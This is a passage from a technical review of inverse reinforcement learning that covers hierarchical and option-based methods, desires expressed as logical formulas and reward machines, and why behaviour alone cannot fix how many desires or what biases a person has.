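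When the options are known, a computer can calculate the same sum without the list. The choice of option depends only on the current state, so the computer can go through the recording step by step, calculating the total probability that the driver has made exactly the recorded moves so far and is now free to choose a new option. Each total depends only on the earlier totals, much as in the forward pass of the switching models, so the amount of computation grows roughly with the square of the recording's length.

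The problem is harder when the observer doesn't know which routines a person has. A grid of 25 cells with four possible moves in each allows 4²⁵ deterministic policies, about a thousand trillion, and the person's routines could be any set of them. The observer has to average over these sets as well, which is practical only with a strong prior about which routines are plausible.

### Taxis and Wikipedia

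Cundy and Filan tested the model on a simulated taxi in a five-by-five grid with four landmarks. The driver picks up a passenger at one landmark and receives a reward of 20 for delivering her to another. Each move carries a penalty of 1, except that up to five cells can be entered without penalty, perhaps because they have little traffic. The observer must infer which cells carry no penalty.

The demonstrations were five trips by a simulated driver who planned with options. The observer knew only that she had at most three options, each leading to one of 16 cells near the landmarks. Given the right value of β, the hierarchical model assigned a probability of 0.55 to the true reward function, while the flat model assigned it less than 0.03. In a related test with known options, the probability that the flat model assigned to the true reward function kept falling as trips were added. The simulated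 driver planned exactly as the hierarchical model assumes, so this is a best case for that model.

Cundy and Filan tested the model on real people using Wikispeedia, a game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another in as few clicks as possible. From a player's first few clicks, the model predicted which of two articles was the target. The other was a random article the same number of clicks away. Each simulated player had routines for reaching the most common pages, such as "United States" and "Europe", and the fit was best with about 150 routines. Average accuracy was 62% without routines and 66% with them, compared with 50% for random guessing.

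The gain is modest, though the result matched that of an earlier method that compares the texts of the articles. It's also unclear whether players plan with routines. A flat model with a small bonus for visiting well-known pages might predict the same clicks, and Cundy and Filan didn't test one.

Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, apply a similar sum to a richer hierarchy. An engineer supplies a network of the ways tasks can be broken down. For example, "make soup" might become "pick up the onion", "chop it" and "cook", each with several possible methods. The model gives higher probability to methods that take less effort, again by a Boltzmann rule. To find the probability of each candidate goal, it sums over the possible breakdowns, the orders in which the person might carry out the steps and how far she might have got.

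An earlier method could only accept or reject a goal. If a cook picked up an onion, chopped it and then picked up a plate that no soup recipe uses, that method ruled out soup, whereas the new one still gives soup some probability. The new method outperformed the earlier one on two standard benchmarks, using a planner to approximate the sum. However, the observer must list the possible goals and all the ways of pursuing them.

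*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) avoids a fixed list of goals by inferring short computer programs that describe the subgoals and their order. Like Cundy and Filan, it assumes that people plan imperfectly, and it allows for mistakes in both the choice of steps and the movements that carry them out. In *SPLASH!* (2025), people demonstrate a long competitive game by choosing directly from a set of predefined routines, so their choices are recorded and don't have to be inferred.

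### Learning routines and rewards together

HIRL and Cundy and Filan's method each produce one reward function, whereas *Option Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hwang, Lee and Hwang, 2019) fits one for each option. The options themselves come from another algorithm or from the designer. If the demonstrator's routines are already optimal, no small change to them can increase her expected return. The method uses this fact to derive linear equations for the value of each action within each option, and it derives a second set from small changes to when each option stops.

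The equations have many solutions. Potential shaping turns each solution into rewards, and the method selects combinations of rewards under which departing from the demonstrator's policy loses the most reward. In one test, a car with a weak engine has to roll back and gain speed before it can climb a hill. It has one option for gaining speed and one for climbing. Even when the demonstrations included random errors, the fitted rewards led to a policy that reached the top.

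*Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (Chen, Lan and Aggarwal, 2022) presents H-AIRL, which also learns the options. Like other adversarial methods, H-AIRL trains a policy against a classifier. The policy has two levels, one that picks an option and one that picks an action within it. The classifier contains a function f of the state, the previous option, the new option and the action, and f serves as the reward. The recordings don't show the options, so another network samples likely ones, and the method alternates between sampling and training, as in expectation-maximisation.

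A two-level policy can learn several options that all do the same thing, a failure that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls option collapse. H-AIRL counters this with a term in its objective that strengthens the link between the chosen option and the resulting behaviour. In a simulated task where a four-legged robot must push a box aside to enter a room, H-AIRL scored 113.9, close to the demonstrator's 116.0. Without the extra term, it scored 81.6.

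If training succeeds completely, the reward f learned by this procedure only restates the policy, just like the reward in Rawat and Rust's example. The classifier estimates the probability that a choice came from the demonstrator as exp(f) / (exp(f) + π), where π is the probability that the policy makes that choice. When the classifier can't distinguish the demonstrator's choices from the policy's, this estimate is ½, so f equals log π. Venuto, Chakravorty and colleagues (2020), in *oIRL*, had already tried to avoid tying rewards to one environment by learning option-level rewards separate from its transitions.

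*Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (MH-AIRL; Chen, Tamboli and colleagues, 2023) extends H-AIRL to demonstrations of many tasks, without labels for either tasks or options. It adds a task variable that stays the same throughout a demonstration, while the option can change at every step, and the reward depends on both. In a simulated kitchen, each task consisted of four jobs, such as moving the kettle or opening the microwave, in a particular order. MH-AIRL scored 353 out of 400 on average, and the version without a task variable scored 84 because it had to learn one average policy for all the tasks.

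### Steps towards one desire, or several desires

Suppose a shopper always goes to the bank and then to the bakery. She may go to the bank to get cash for the bread, or she may have a bill to pay there. HIRL would find and reward the same two subgoals in either case. If the bakery starts taking cards, she will stop going to the bank in the first case but not in the second. HIRL can't predict this difference, because it rewards the bank visit without representing its purpose. Similarly, a driver may pull up beside the car in front before reversing into a space. If the space is long enough to enter forwards, she has no reason to pull up first, but the reward learned earlier still includes a bonus for doing so.

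So HIRL and GORDON represent steps, some of which may also be desires. This suits their purpose, since the robot has only one task to complete. The subgoals are more likely to be only steps when the analyst finds them from changes in movement, because people often change how they move for purely mechanical reasons.

Unlike the earlier models, Cundy and Filan's model separates desires from habits, but it isn't specifically a model of several desires. Its one reward function can include only as many desires as a weighted sum allows. If the driver sometimes wants to go home and sometimes wants to see a friend, the observer still needs a separate reward function for each kind of trip, or a state that includes her destination.

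Option-compatible inverse reinforcement learning has one reward per option. These rewards look more like separate desires, but the car gains speed only to climb the hill. Hwang and colleagues also merge the rewards into a single function before comparing their results with those of other methods, weighting each option's reward by how often the demonstrator would choose that option.

MH-AIRL comes closest to representing both levels. When Chen and colleagues trained it on demonstrations of a simulated robot travelling to 100 different places, it learned four options, for moving up, down, left and right. These options are routines rather than desires. The demonstrator wanted to reach a destination, which the task variable represents. Because the task variable stays fixed during each demonstration, MH-AIRL resembles the models with one reward function per demonstration, and it can't by itself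 show whether a demonstrator wanted one thing or several during a trip.

People can also care about how they carry out a routine. A passenger may want both to get to the station and to have a smooth ride. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) allows for this by giving a machine one reward for its choice of options and another for its behaviour within them. It derives both rewards from written instructions rather than from demonstrations.

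### Subgoals, routines and rewards in new settings

HIRL carries its subgoals over to changed conditions. Krishnan and colleagues moved the parked cars and the starting position by random amounts after collecting the demonstrations. Policies learned with subgoals kept working when the starting position changed and, to some extent, when the parked cars moved, while policies copied directly from the demonstrations did worse. A driver starting from a different angle has to steer differently but still needs to get into position before reversing. However, the subgoals are regions at fixed coordinates, so they would be useless for a parking space on the other side of the road.

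The routines that MH-AIRL learns from demonstrations can be useful in new environments. Chen and colleagues took the four movement options from the first environment and used them as the starting point for learning in two others, a set of rooms and a maze, each with four difficult destinations. Without new demonstrations, the robot learned much faster than with standard methods that started from scratch. But the researchers gave it a new reward for reaching each destination, so the test did not show whether the fitted reward would also be useful elsewhere.

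Work from 2026 has made routines easier to reuse, though each new task still needs a goal or reward. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a routine learned in one task's states can't simply run in another's, even when both tasks need the same skill, such as opening a door. The states first need a description that leaves out irrelevant differences. *Exploiting Local Dynamics Regularity for Reusable Skills in Offline Hierarchical RL* (2026) tested this with five rooms that differed only in their coordinates. An ordinary policy trained in one room failed in the others, but it succeeded in all of them with an added representation, trained on every room, that treats situations as alike if the same actions solve them. In *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* (2026), the low-level skills stay frozen and only a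 new high-level controller learns. This method matched or beat its competitors in most of the environments, including on new layouts.

Hwang and colleagues tested the fitted reward on new tasks in a four-room environment. The start was in the upper left, and the original goal was in a corner of the lower right room. For the new tasks, they moved the goal to random places within that room. The learner received a mixture of the new task's own reward and the fitted reward, and it learned fastest when the fitted reward made up 80% of the mixture. A maximum-entropy reward did not help in this way. The fitted reward probably worked because the shaping builds the values of the old environment into it, so it shows directly which moves lead towards the lower right room. For the same reason, it could mislead the learner if someone blocked a doorway.

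Cundy and Filan didn't test their fitted rewards in a new environment, where separating the driver's desires from her habits should help most. If she moves to another city, she'll still want to get home quickly, but she won't have a familiar road to work. A flat model might predict that she'll keep making detours past her workplace. The hierarchical model wouldn't, but the observer would still have to guess which roads she learns first to predict her routes.

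## Desires written as logical expressions

Someone who wants breakfast can go to a café or cook at home. If she cooks, she may first need to buy coffee and milk, in either order. Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires*, use this kind of example to argue that observers should distinguish a desire from the goals that satisfy it. Their model formalizes the alternative that Jara-Ettinger, a co-author, later recommended in his critique of reward functions. In it, a desire is an expression that joins simple goals, such as reaching a certain place, with "and", "or" and "then".

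### From a desire to a path

A grammar defines the possible desires. Its main rule is that a desire is either a single goal or two smaller desires joined by one of the three connectives. Because the rule can apply to its own results, it generates expressions of any length. The prior gives longer expressions a lower probability.

Take the desire "coffee and milk, or just tea, and then a scone". Three sequences of goals satisfy it:

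- tea, scone
- coffee, milk, scone
- milk, coffee, scone

Velez-Ginorio and colleagues call these sequences "intentions", but each is a list of goals rather than a reward function. The utility U(I) of a sequence I is the reward for satisfying the desire minus the cost of reaching each goal in turn. The person chooses a sequence with probability proportional to exp(U(I)/τ), which is the Boltzmann rule with 1/τ in place of β. She then takes an efficient route to each goal.

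The same desire therefore produces different rewards in different situations. If the tea shop is next door, she will probably choose tea, and reaching the tea shop is rewarding until she has tea. Getting the scone then becomes rewarding. On a street with no tea shop, the coffee and the milk are rewarding instead. Once she has satisfied the whole desire, these rewards disappear.

One reward function could do the same on an extended state that records which goals she has reached, but the logical expression is often much shorter. Four goals joined by "and" need 16 memory states, one for each combination of goals reached so far, while the expression contains only four goals and three connectives. The expression also specifies what the state has to record, which the observer would otherwise have to know in advance.

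### From a path back to a desire

The observer sees only the path. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a desire D is

P(D | path) ∝ P(D) × Σ P(path | I) × P(I | D)

where the sum runs over the goal sequences that satisfy D.

In one of the displays, an agent visits A and then C, which are equally close to the start, so the reverse order would have been just as short. Only the observed order satisfies the desire "A then C", but both orders satisfy "A and C", so an agent with the second desire would choose the observed order only half the time. The path is therefore twice as likely under "A then C". The two expressions have the same length and so the same prior, which makes the odds two to one in favor of "A then C".

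| Desire | Orders that satisfy it | Probability of the order, one day | Same order on two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A then C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 2 | ½ | ¼ |

After a second identical day the odds are four to one, assuming that someone with the desire "A and C" chooses the order afresh each day. If she usually goes to A first out of habit, the second day adds little evidence.

A third possibility, "A or B, and then C", also fits the path. The model assigns it a low probability because the expression is longer and allows a route through B that the agent didn't take.

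The strength of the evidence depends on the map. Suppose the path cost is higher by τ when C comes first. Someone who wants A and C in either order will then choose A first 73% of the time, so that choice favours "A then C" over "either order" by only 1.4 to one. Choosing C first favours "C then A" by 3.7 to one, because someone who didn't care about the order would choose it less often.

### A test with three places

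Velez-Ginorio and colleagues showed 33 people 19 displays of an agent travelling to one or more of three places, eight covering one day and eleven covering two. For each display, participants rated how strongly they believed the agent had each of three desires, described in English. The model's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.92. An alternative model had the same grammar and the same preference for short expressions, but treated every desire that fitted the path as an equally good explanation, regardless of how much effort the alternatives would have taken. Its correlation was 0.80. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.009 to 0.18, so the size of the advantage is quite uncertain.

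Since both models use logical expressions, comparing them tests whether people take costs and alternative routes into account. Testing whether people need logical expressions to represent desires would require a rival model without them. The three desires on offer were also the three to which the model assigned the highest probability, so the ratings show that people rank these candidates much as the model does, but not that they would have thought of them unprompted. With only three places, a computer can search all the short expressions, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on an ordinary street. The agents also all knew the whole map, whereas someone who walks past a closer café may not know it is there.

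### Several lists for the same job

Two days of observations were enough to suggest an order, but inferring an "or" usually takes more. In *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action*, Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2015) studied a case in which people see a warehouse worker do the same job eight times, taking items to a destination. Each job has one or more lists of items, and the worker follows one list per delivery, so the desire is an "or" of several "then" sequences. The worker may also pick up extra items along the way, so the items she carries don't directly show what was on her list.

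The model combines approximately efficient planning with the Chinese restaurant process that Choi and Kim used to group demonstrations, except that each group shares a list instead of a reward function. The concentration parameter was only 0.015, so after seven deliveries the prior probability that the eighth needs a new list is about 0.2%. The model therefore adds a list only when the existing ones explain a path badly.

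In one job, every path included item 5 along with other items. The workers had made detours only for item 5, so both people and the model inferred that the list contained only that item. Over 22 jobs and 29 participants, the model's correlation with people's answers was 0.973. The correlation was 0.644 for a version that analysed each path separately and 0.495 for a rule that assumed workers wanted everything they picked up.

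Nakahashi and colleagues also simulated a helper that watched some deliveries and then fetched an item for a worker. With only a few observations, it did almost as well as a helper that knew the true lists.

They point out that their model chooses among lists without considering how much effort each would take. That is reasonable in a warehouse where a scheduler assigns the lists, but not for someone deciding between coffee and tea. The model of Velez-Ginorio and colleagues does consider effort, though they tested it on much simpler tasks.

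### Temporal logic

"And", "or" and "then" can't express a desire to avoid something. Engineers have long used temporal logic, a family of formal languages with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", to state requirements like "always stay out of the water and eventually reach the charger". *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2017) searches for the most probable requirement of this kind given the demonstrations. In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021), Shah, Kamath and colleagues inferred formulas that were over 90% similar to the true ones, both in a simulated domain and when people set a real table.

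In the related *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), each formula has a part that must always hold, a part that must eventually hold and a part that fixes an order. When a demonstration satisfies two formulas, the more restrictive one gets the higher likelihood. A formula with n clauses has 2ⁿ combinations of true and false clauses, so each extra clause that the demonstration satisfies doubles the likelihood. For A and C at equal distances, this agrees with the calculation above. But the rule does not depend on the map. It doubles the likelihood even when going to C first would mean a long detour, in which case the observed order is almost no evidence for a fixed order.

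In *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021), the user instead writes the formulas, using a version of the logic that also measures how well a demonstration satisfies each one. If a robot must stay at least one square from every obstacle and never comes closer than three squares, it satisfies the requirement with a margin of two. The method ranks the demonstrations by a weighted sum of these margins and turns the ranking into rewards.

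On a five-by-five grid, Puranic and colleagues' method needed three demonstrations, one of them bad, while maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning needed at least 60 good ones and still recovered the reward less accurately. When there were several goals to visit in sequence, the older method failed altogether. This comparison fairly measures how much a formula helps, but not how well the two methods infer desires, because Puranic and colleagues' method starts with a description of the task. When the goals can be visited in any order, their method also tries every possible order, and there are 2 orders for two goals but 120 for five.

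### Inferring a reward machine

The language used to express desires can affect the inference before anyone observes any behaviour. A reward machine can represent "A then C" with three memory states, or nodes: nothing done, A done, and both done. "A and C" needs a fourth node, for C done but not A. A method that favours machines with few nodes therefore favours the ordered desire, whereas one that favours short expressions treats the two equally.

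Reward machines can also express degrees of preference. In the model of Velez-Ginorio and colleagues, "coffee or tea" gives the same reward whichever drink the person gets. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, simulated a demonstrator who earned a reward of 2 for bringing strong coffee to an office and 1 for bringing weak coffee. To infer the reward machine, they calculate how probable the demonstrator's actions would be under a candidate machine, then change the candidate at random, mostly keeping changes that improve the fit. A prior favours machines in which most events earn nothing and leave the node unchanged.

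A policy trained on the inferred machine earned an average reward of 2.0 per episode, compared with 1.37 for the demonstrator, who made mistakes. However, the method needed 300 episodes of 100 steps each. The researchers also supplied the number of nodes, the possible reward values and the labels that mark places such as the office.

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, infer the machine more directly from differences in behavior. If someone acts differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must have led to different nodes. Each such pair of histories becomes a constraint, and a logic solver finds the smallest machine that satisfies them all. In a test where a robot patrolled four rooms in order, histories of up to six steps were enough to recover the machine, apart from the names of its nodes.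 Histories of up to 256 steps are guaranteed to be enough, based on the number of states times the square of the maximum number of nodes (16 × 4²).

The method assumes that the observer knows the probability of every action after every history up to the chosen length. Even then, the observer can recover only a machine that produces the same behaviour. In a block-stacking task with a forbidden arrangement, more than 1,000 four-node machine structures fitted equally well. The robot moved at random both after succeeding and after failing, so its later actions did not distinguish the two outcomes.

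In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026), the same researchers later removed the need for labels. Their method works out which states count as the same event while it infers the machine. It can also request extensions of particular trajectories instead of requiring all of them at once. But the labels it finds are groups of squares on one grid. It may group two squares because they play the same part in the task without identifying that both contain coffee machines, which an observer would need to know on another grid.

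### Searching for candidate desires

The number of possible expressions grows quickly with the number of goals they contain. With ten goals and three connectives, there are 300 expressions that contain two goals, 18,000 that contain three and 1.35 million that contain four, although many of them mean the same thing. Reward machines have the same problem: with three nodes, three kinds of event and two possible rewards, there are about 10 million ways to fill in the table, and adding a fourth node raises this to 69 billion.

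People seem to avoid the problem by considering only a few plausible goals. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) asked 100 people to guess which word someone was spelling with lettered blocks. Their model proposes words that complete the letters already in place, then discards those that would make the latest moves irrational. If "ink" is in place, the model can propose "pink", then discard it once the player puts a T on top of the P. The overlap between the model's guesses and people's was between 0.33 and 0.36, compared with 0.31 for a model that considered all 145 to 807 possible words. The difference is small, but the first model needed to keep as few as two guesses in memory.

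Language models can similarly propose candidates, because they have learned from text what people commonly want. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model suggests possible preferences, and Bayes' rule gives the probability of each. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) uses the same two steps, but its candidates are programs that choose actions. These programs can predict behaviour well without separating what someone wants from how she usually behaves.

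Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues' *GRACE* (2025) uses reward functions written in Python. A language model writes several candidates, a program tests whether they score the demonstrator's states above other states, and the language model revises the code where it fails. In a set of simulated mazes, eight demonstrations per task were enough. On a task that involved opening two doors, policies trained on these rewards always succeeded, compared with 37% for an adversarial method that had 2,000 demonstrations. However, the adversarial method had to work from images, while the code read a grid of labelled objects. The code can be reused across tasks. Because its input is only the present state, it can express "and" and "or", but it can express "then" only if the state shows what has already happened.

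### The same expression on a new map

An expression such as "coffee, then the office" contains no coordinates, so it applies to any map that has coffee and an office. The planner computes new costs and a new route. By contrast, Puranic and colleagues' rewards are tied to particular squares and can serve as a starting point only on a new map of the same size. Their formulas would apply more widely than the rewards derived from them.

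*Rational Inverse Reasoning* used a richer language and tested inferred desires in new settings, which Velez-Ginorio and colleagues didn't do. Its programs set goals based on what is in the scene, and they can include constraints that must hold throughout the task. For example, the program for "put the utensils in the pot upright, in size order" finds whatever utensils are present and sorts them. Programs can also contain conditions, such as moving the circles if there is a triangle and the boxes otherwise.

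A vision-language model proposes the programs, and a planner estimates how likely the demonstration would be under each. If someone keeps a mug upright all the way to a coaster, the planner checks how many efficient ways of moving the mug would have tilted it. If most would have, the upright path is strong evidence that the person wanted the mug upright, by the same reasoning that favours "A then C".

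In simulated tasks about arranging objects, programs inferred from three demonstrations succeeded in 59% of new scenes, compared with 22% when the vision-language model worked without the planner's scores. On tasks that also involved conditions or counting, the figures fell to 24% and 14%. On a real robot, the method inferred the right program for three of four long tasks. After three demonstrations, the robot's plans satisfied the true task in 57% of new scenes, compared with 10% without the scores.

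The researchers still had to supply basic relations such as "in", "on" and "holding", and the robot could only pick up, move and place things. If a person cares about something that these relations can't describe, no program built from them will express it.

An expression can also carry steps from one situation into another where they aren't needed. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues mention someone who wants to shoot a water gun and has to fill it, pump it and press the trigger, in that order. An observer could write this as a desire to fill, then pump, then press, but the order comes from how the water gun works. If she had one with an electric pump, she would skip the pumping, but an observer using the old expression would predict that she looks for something to pump.

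## Whether behaviour can show how many desires there are

Suppose a woman passes a café every morning and goes in about half the time. A model with one reward function for coffee and another for getting to work early may well fit her behaviour better than a single reward function would, but that doesn't show that she has two desires that take turns. Several other things could make her act differently in what looks like the same situation, and a method that can add reward functions may represent any of them as an extra desire.

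### Other reasons for inconsistent behaviour

She may have no clear preference and decide more or less at random. But a real desire for coffee should affect more than one decision. On the mornings when she goes in, she should also be more willing to queue or to accept a coffee from a colleague, whereas a random choice at the café door wouldn't help predict her other decisions. Similarly, in a public goods game, someone who sometimes wants to cooperate would probably pay attention to whether others are cooperating, while an erratic player might not. Hausladen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.14 between Switchers' contributions and those of the other players, compared with 0.41 for the other types.

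A bias can also look like a change of desire. In an essay on inverse reinforcement learning with a wrong model of the person, Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and starts on the last one. After she has waited six days, a model that allows only random mistakes assigns a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort. When she then writes it, the model attributes the whole sequence to randomness. A second model allows for hyperbolic discounting, an especially strong preference for the present, and never assigns a high probability to her not caring about the paper.

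A third explanation is a switching model, in which Alice wants to relax for eight days and to work on the ninth. One could test this by offering her, a week ahead, a way to commit to an early start. She has a reason to accept if she wants the paper finished but keeps putting it off, but not if for now she only wants to relax.

False beliefs cause similar confusion. Steinhardt and Evans mention someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes she knew the opening hours will conclude she wanted a walk. If she then learns the hours and stays at home the next evening, a switching model can explain this as a loss of interest in walking, although she only ever wanted a drink. Telling her the hours before she sets out would distinguish the two explanations, because someone who wants a walk will go anyway.

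*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) simulates people who compare short pieces of a robot's journey across a grid to a goal. They judge each piece by the rewards along it plus the value they expect afterwards. One of them falsely believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot can pass through a wall and come out on the other side, and this gives her very different ideas about which positions are good. If two pieces have the same length and end in the same place, the expected later value cancels out, so a false belief about it can't affect the comparison. Using such pairs also made the reward function faster to learn.

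Perhaps the woman goes into the café only when it rains, and the observer hasn't recorded the weather. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually interpret random-looking choices this way, using models in which people always take the best action but know things the analyst doesn't. The resulting choice probabilities can have the same form as those of a Boltzmann policy, so the analyst may be unable to tell a careless person from a well-informed one. Recording the weather would settle this case, but an analyst who has tried many features without success can't rule out that another unrecorded feature explains the choices.

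She may also buy coffee only if she had none the day before. The observer can check this by comparing mornings with the same recent history. If she makes the same choice on those mornings, memory explains her choices. She could still have a second desire, because the memory may trigger it, as it did for the frustrated traveller in the tests of the *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (PRISM). One reward function with enough memory can reproduce the behaviour of two that switch, so the two accounts may only be different descriptions of the same behaviour.

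### Rewards that are themselves random

The reward may also vary. Suppose one café always serves a coffee worth 4 to her, while another serves one worth 0 or 10 with equal probability. The second is better on average, but a cautious person may usually choose the first. An observer who assumes fixed rewards would conclude that she likes the first café's coffee more, and might infer another desire from her occasional visits to the second. If the second café started serving a coffee worth exactly 5 every day, a cautious person would switch to it, but someone who went to the first café for the company would have no reason to.

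Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer a probability distribution of rewards for each state and action instead of one number. Ordinary methods compare the average returns of the demonstrator and the learned policy, while theirs compares the whole distributions of returns. It penalises a reward model if there is any return that the learned policy is more likely than the demonstrator to exceed.

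They tested this on a small grid with two good destinations, one of which had a variable reward. A cautious simulated traveller chose the reliable destination in nine of ten trips. From these trips, the method inferred that both destinations were good and that one had a variable reward. A Bayesian method that matched only average returns missed the variation.

However, the researchers have to choose the demonstrator's attitude to risk in advance. A traveller may avoid a place because its reward varies and she is cautious, or because its reward is low. The demonstrations can favour the first explanation only if the researchers assume an attitude to risk. Wu and colleagues say that their method finds a compatible reward distribution, not a uniquely correct one.

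### What someone wants and how badly she plans

An analyst who tries to infer both a person's desires and her mistakes can't separate them from behaviour alone, as Mindermann and Armstrong proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018).

They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all her skills, habits and biases. If π is her actual policy, a pair explains her behaviour when

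p(R) = π

Every reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the policy π, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always returns π. If a woman goes into the café every morning, each row of this table explains her behaviour perfectly.

| Her planner | Her reward function |
|---|---|
| Chooses sensibly | Likes coffee |
| Chooses whatever is worst for her | Dislikes coffee |
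| Follows a fixed routine, whatever the rewards | Zero for everything |
| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else |

The ambiguity from potential shaping shrinks when the observer sees the same person in different environments. The ambiguity about her planner need not shrink, because the planner could be wrong in every environment. This also matters for a machine that acts on her behalf, because whatever it does, its loss under some reward function will be at least half the largest possible loss.

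Scientists often choose the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. A short program can construct the last two rows of the table from the policy, so those rows are always among the simplest explanations. The second row is the first with two minus signs added, one for the planner and one for the reward function. An observer who prefers simple explanations therefore can't determine whether she likes coffee or dislikes it.

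They also conjecture that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the simplest ones, because it has to describe every human bias in detail. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant numbers affected how much people would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is weaker, because an explanation can contain more information than the behaviour and still be the shortest way to generate it. For example, the laws of physics and a starting state might be the shortest description of everything that happens. The result about the two minus signs doesn't depend on the conjecture.

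### How extra reward functions add to the freedom

A related essay, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, describes a machine that starts by repeatedly pressing the first of two buttons and changes to the other button whenever an outsider presses a switch. The machine may want to press the first button, with the switch overriding that desire. It may want to press the second, with the switch freeing it from a constraint. Or the switch may change what it wants. Even someone who has read the machine's whole program can't tell from its behaviour whether it has one desire or two.

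In the same way, extra reward functions let an analyst attribute behaviour to desires instead of mistakes. Suppose the woman goes into the café on Monday but walks past on Tuesday, in the same state. With one reward function, the analyst must conclude that she is indifferent or made a mistake on one of the days. With two, she may have wanted coffee on Monday and an early start on Tuesday, and chosen perfectly both times. If the analyst allows a new reward function at every step, he can explain any behaviour without assuming that she made a mistake.

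If the planner can also differ between intentions, the analyst can reverse each intention and its planner separately. For example, the person being observed may have wanted coffee on Monday and planned well, but wanted coffee again on Tuesday and planned badly. The analyst can reverse each pair or leave it alone, so one intention gives two explanations and three give 2³ = 8, all of which predict the same behaviour.

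### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People judge each other's desires and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational. For example, the assumption that people don't usually aim for the worst outcome rules out the second row of the table. But the agreement is only partial, and Mindermann and Armstrong cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

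*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more specific assumption, resource rationality, which treats many apparent mistakes as the result of using limited time and memory sensibly. The driver who takes the familiar road past her workplace is an example. The assumption excludes planners that aim for the worst outcome and suggests where to expect mistakes. If someone has more time to think, mistakes caused by hurried planning should become rarer, while a second desire should continue to affect her choices.

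No such assumption will be exactly right. Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone could realistically model human behaviour without error. Their *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) suggests that even very small errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function.

A second reward function can improve a model's fit even when the person has only one desire. Suppose someone chooses between a safe button and one whose reward is lower by 100. In 2% of cases her hand slips and she hits either button at random, so she presses the bad one 1% of the time. A Boltzmann model with β = 1 doesn't account for slips, so fitting it to her choices gives a difference in reward of only log(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6. The slips can be represented by a second reward function that treats the buttons as equally good and applies 2% of the time.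 Adding it fixes the fit and allows the first reward function to represent the full difference of 100.

### Choosing the number of reward functions

Researchers often choose the number of desires by held-out prediction, fitting models to some of the recordings and testing them on the rest. In the mouse labyrinth, PRISM's predictions kept improving as its developers added intentions, but the gains began to level off at four. They chose three, partly because two obvious events in the task, drinking and going home, suggested two intentions, with exploration as the third. They also wanted to compare the results with an earlier model that had three. The choice was reasonable, but it relied on knowledge of the mice's situation as well as the model's fit.

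Different criteria can give different numbers of intentions. Hausladen and colleagues chose two because adding the second produced the largest improvement in held-out log-likelihood, 0.66. They also calculated the Bayesian information criterion, a score that falls with better fit and rises with extra parameters. Lower scores are better, and adding the second intention raised the score by 75.2, so by this criterion one intention was better than two.

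Another approach is to start with too many reward functions and merge those that lead to similar behaviour. *Deep multi-intentional inverse reinforcement learning for cognitive multi-function radar inverse cognition* (2024) does this to try to work out a radar's goals from its behaviour. Mone and colleagues instead look for groups of demonstrations that stay stable as they make the grouping finer or coarser. They distinguish "what happened" from "why it happened", and stable groups are evidence only of what happened.

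A prior such as the Dirichlet process lets the data influence the estimated number of desires, but more data doesn't always lead to the right number. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) proves this for a broad class of models that divide data into groups. If the assumed shape of each group is even slightly wrong, the probability of any particular finite number of groups goes to zero as the data grow, because the model keeps adding groups to correct its errors. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) explains that a wrong prior on how the data divide into groups can also lead to the wrong number.

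A mixture of Boltzmann policies may not meet the technical conditions of these theorems, but the same problem can arise. Suppose a woman has one desire and makes slightly more mistakes than the model expects when she is tired. A second reward function for her tired mornings raises the log-likelihood by 0.01 per morning, and the prior odds are 1,000 to one against it. After 100 mornings, the odds are still about 370 to one against it. After 1,000 mornings, they are about 22 to one in favour, so the extra data has made the analyst more confident in a desire that the woman doesn't have.

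*Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) raises the more basic problem that there may be no true number of groups to find. If an electrode picks up signals from several neurons, there is a true number of neurons. If someone sorts documents into topics, the groups may be only a convenience, and asking for their true number is then meaningless. Desires could be like the neurons or like the topics.

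### Why good prediction isn't enough

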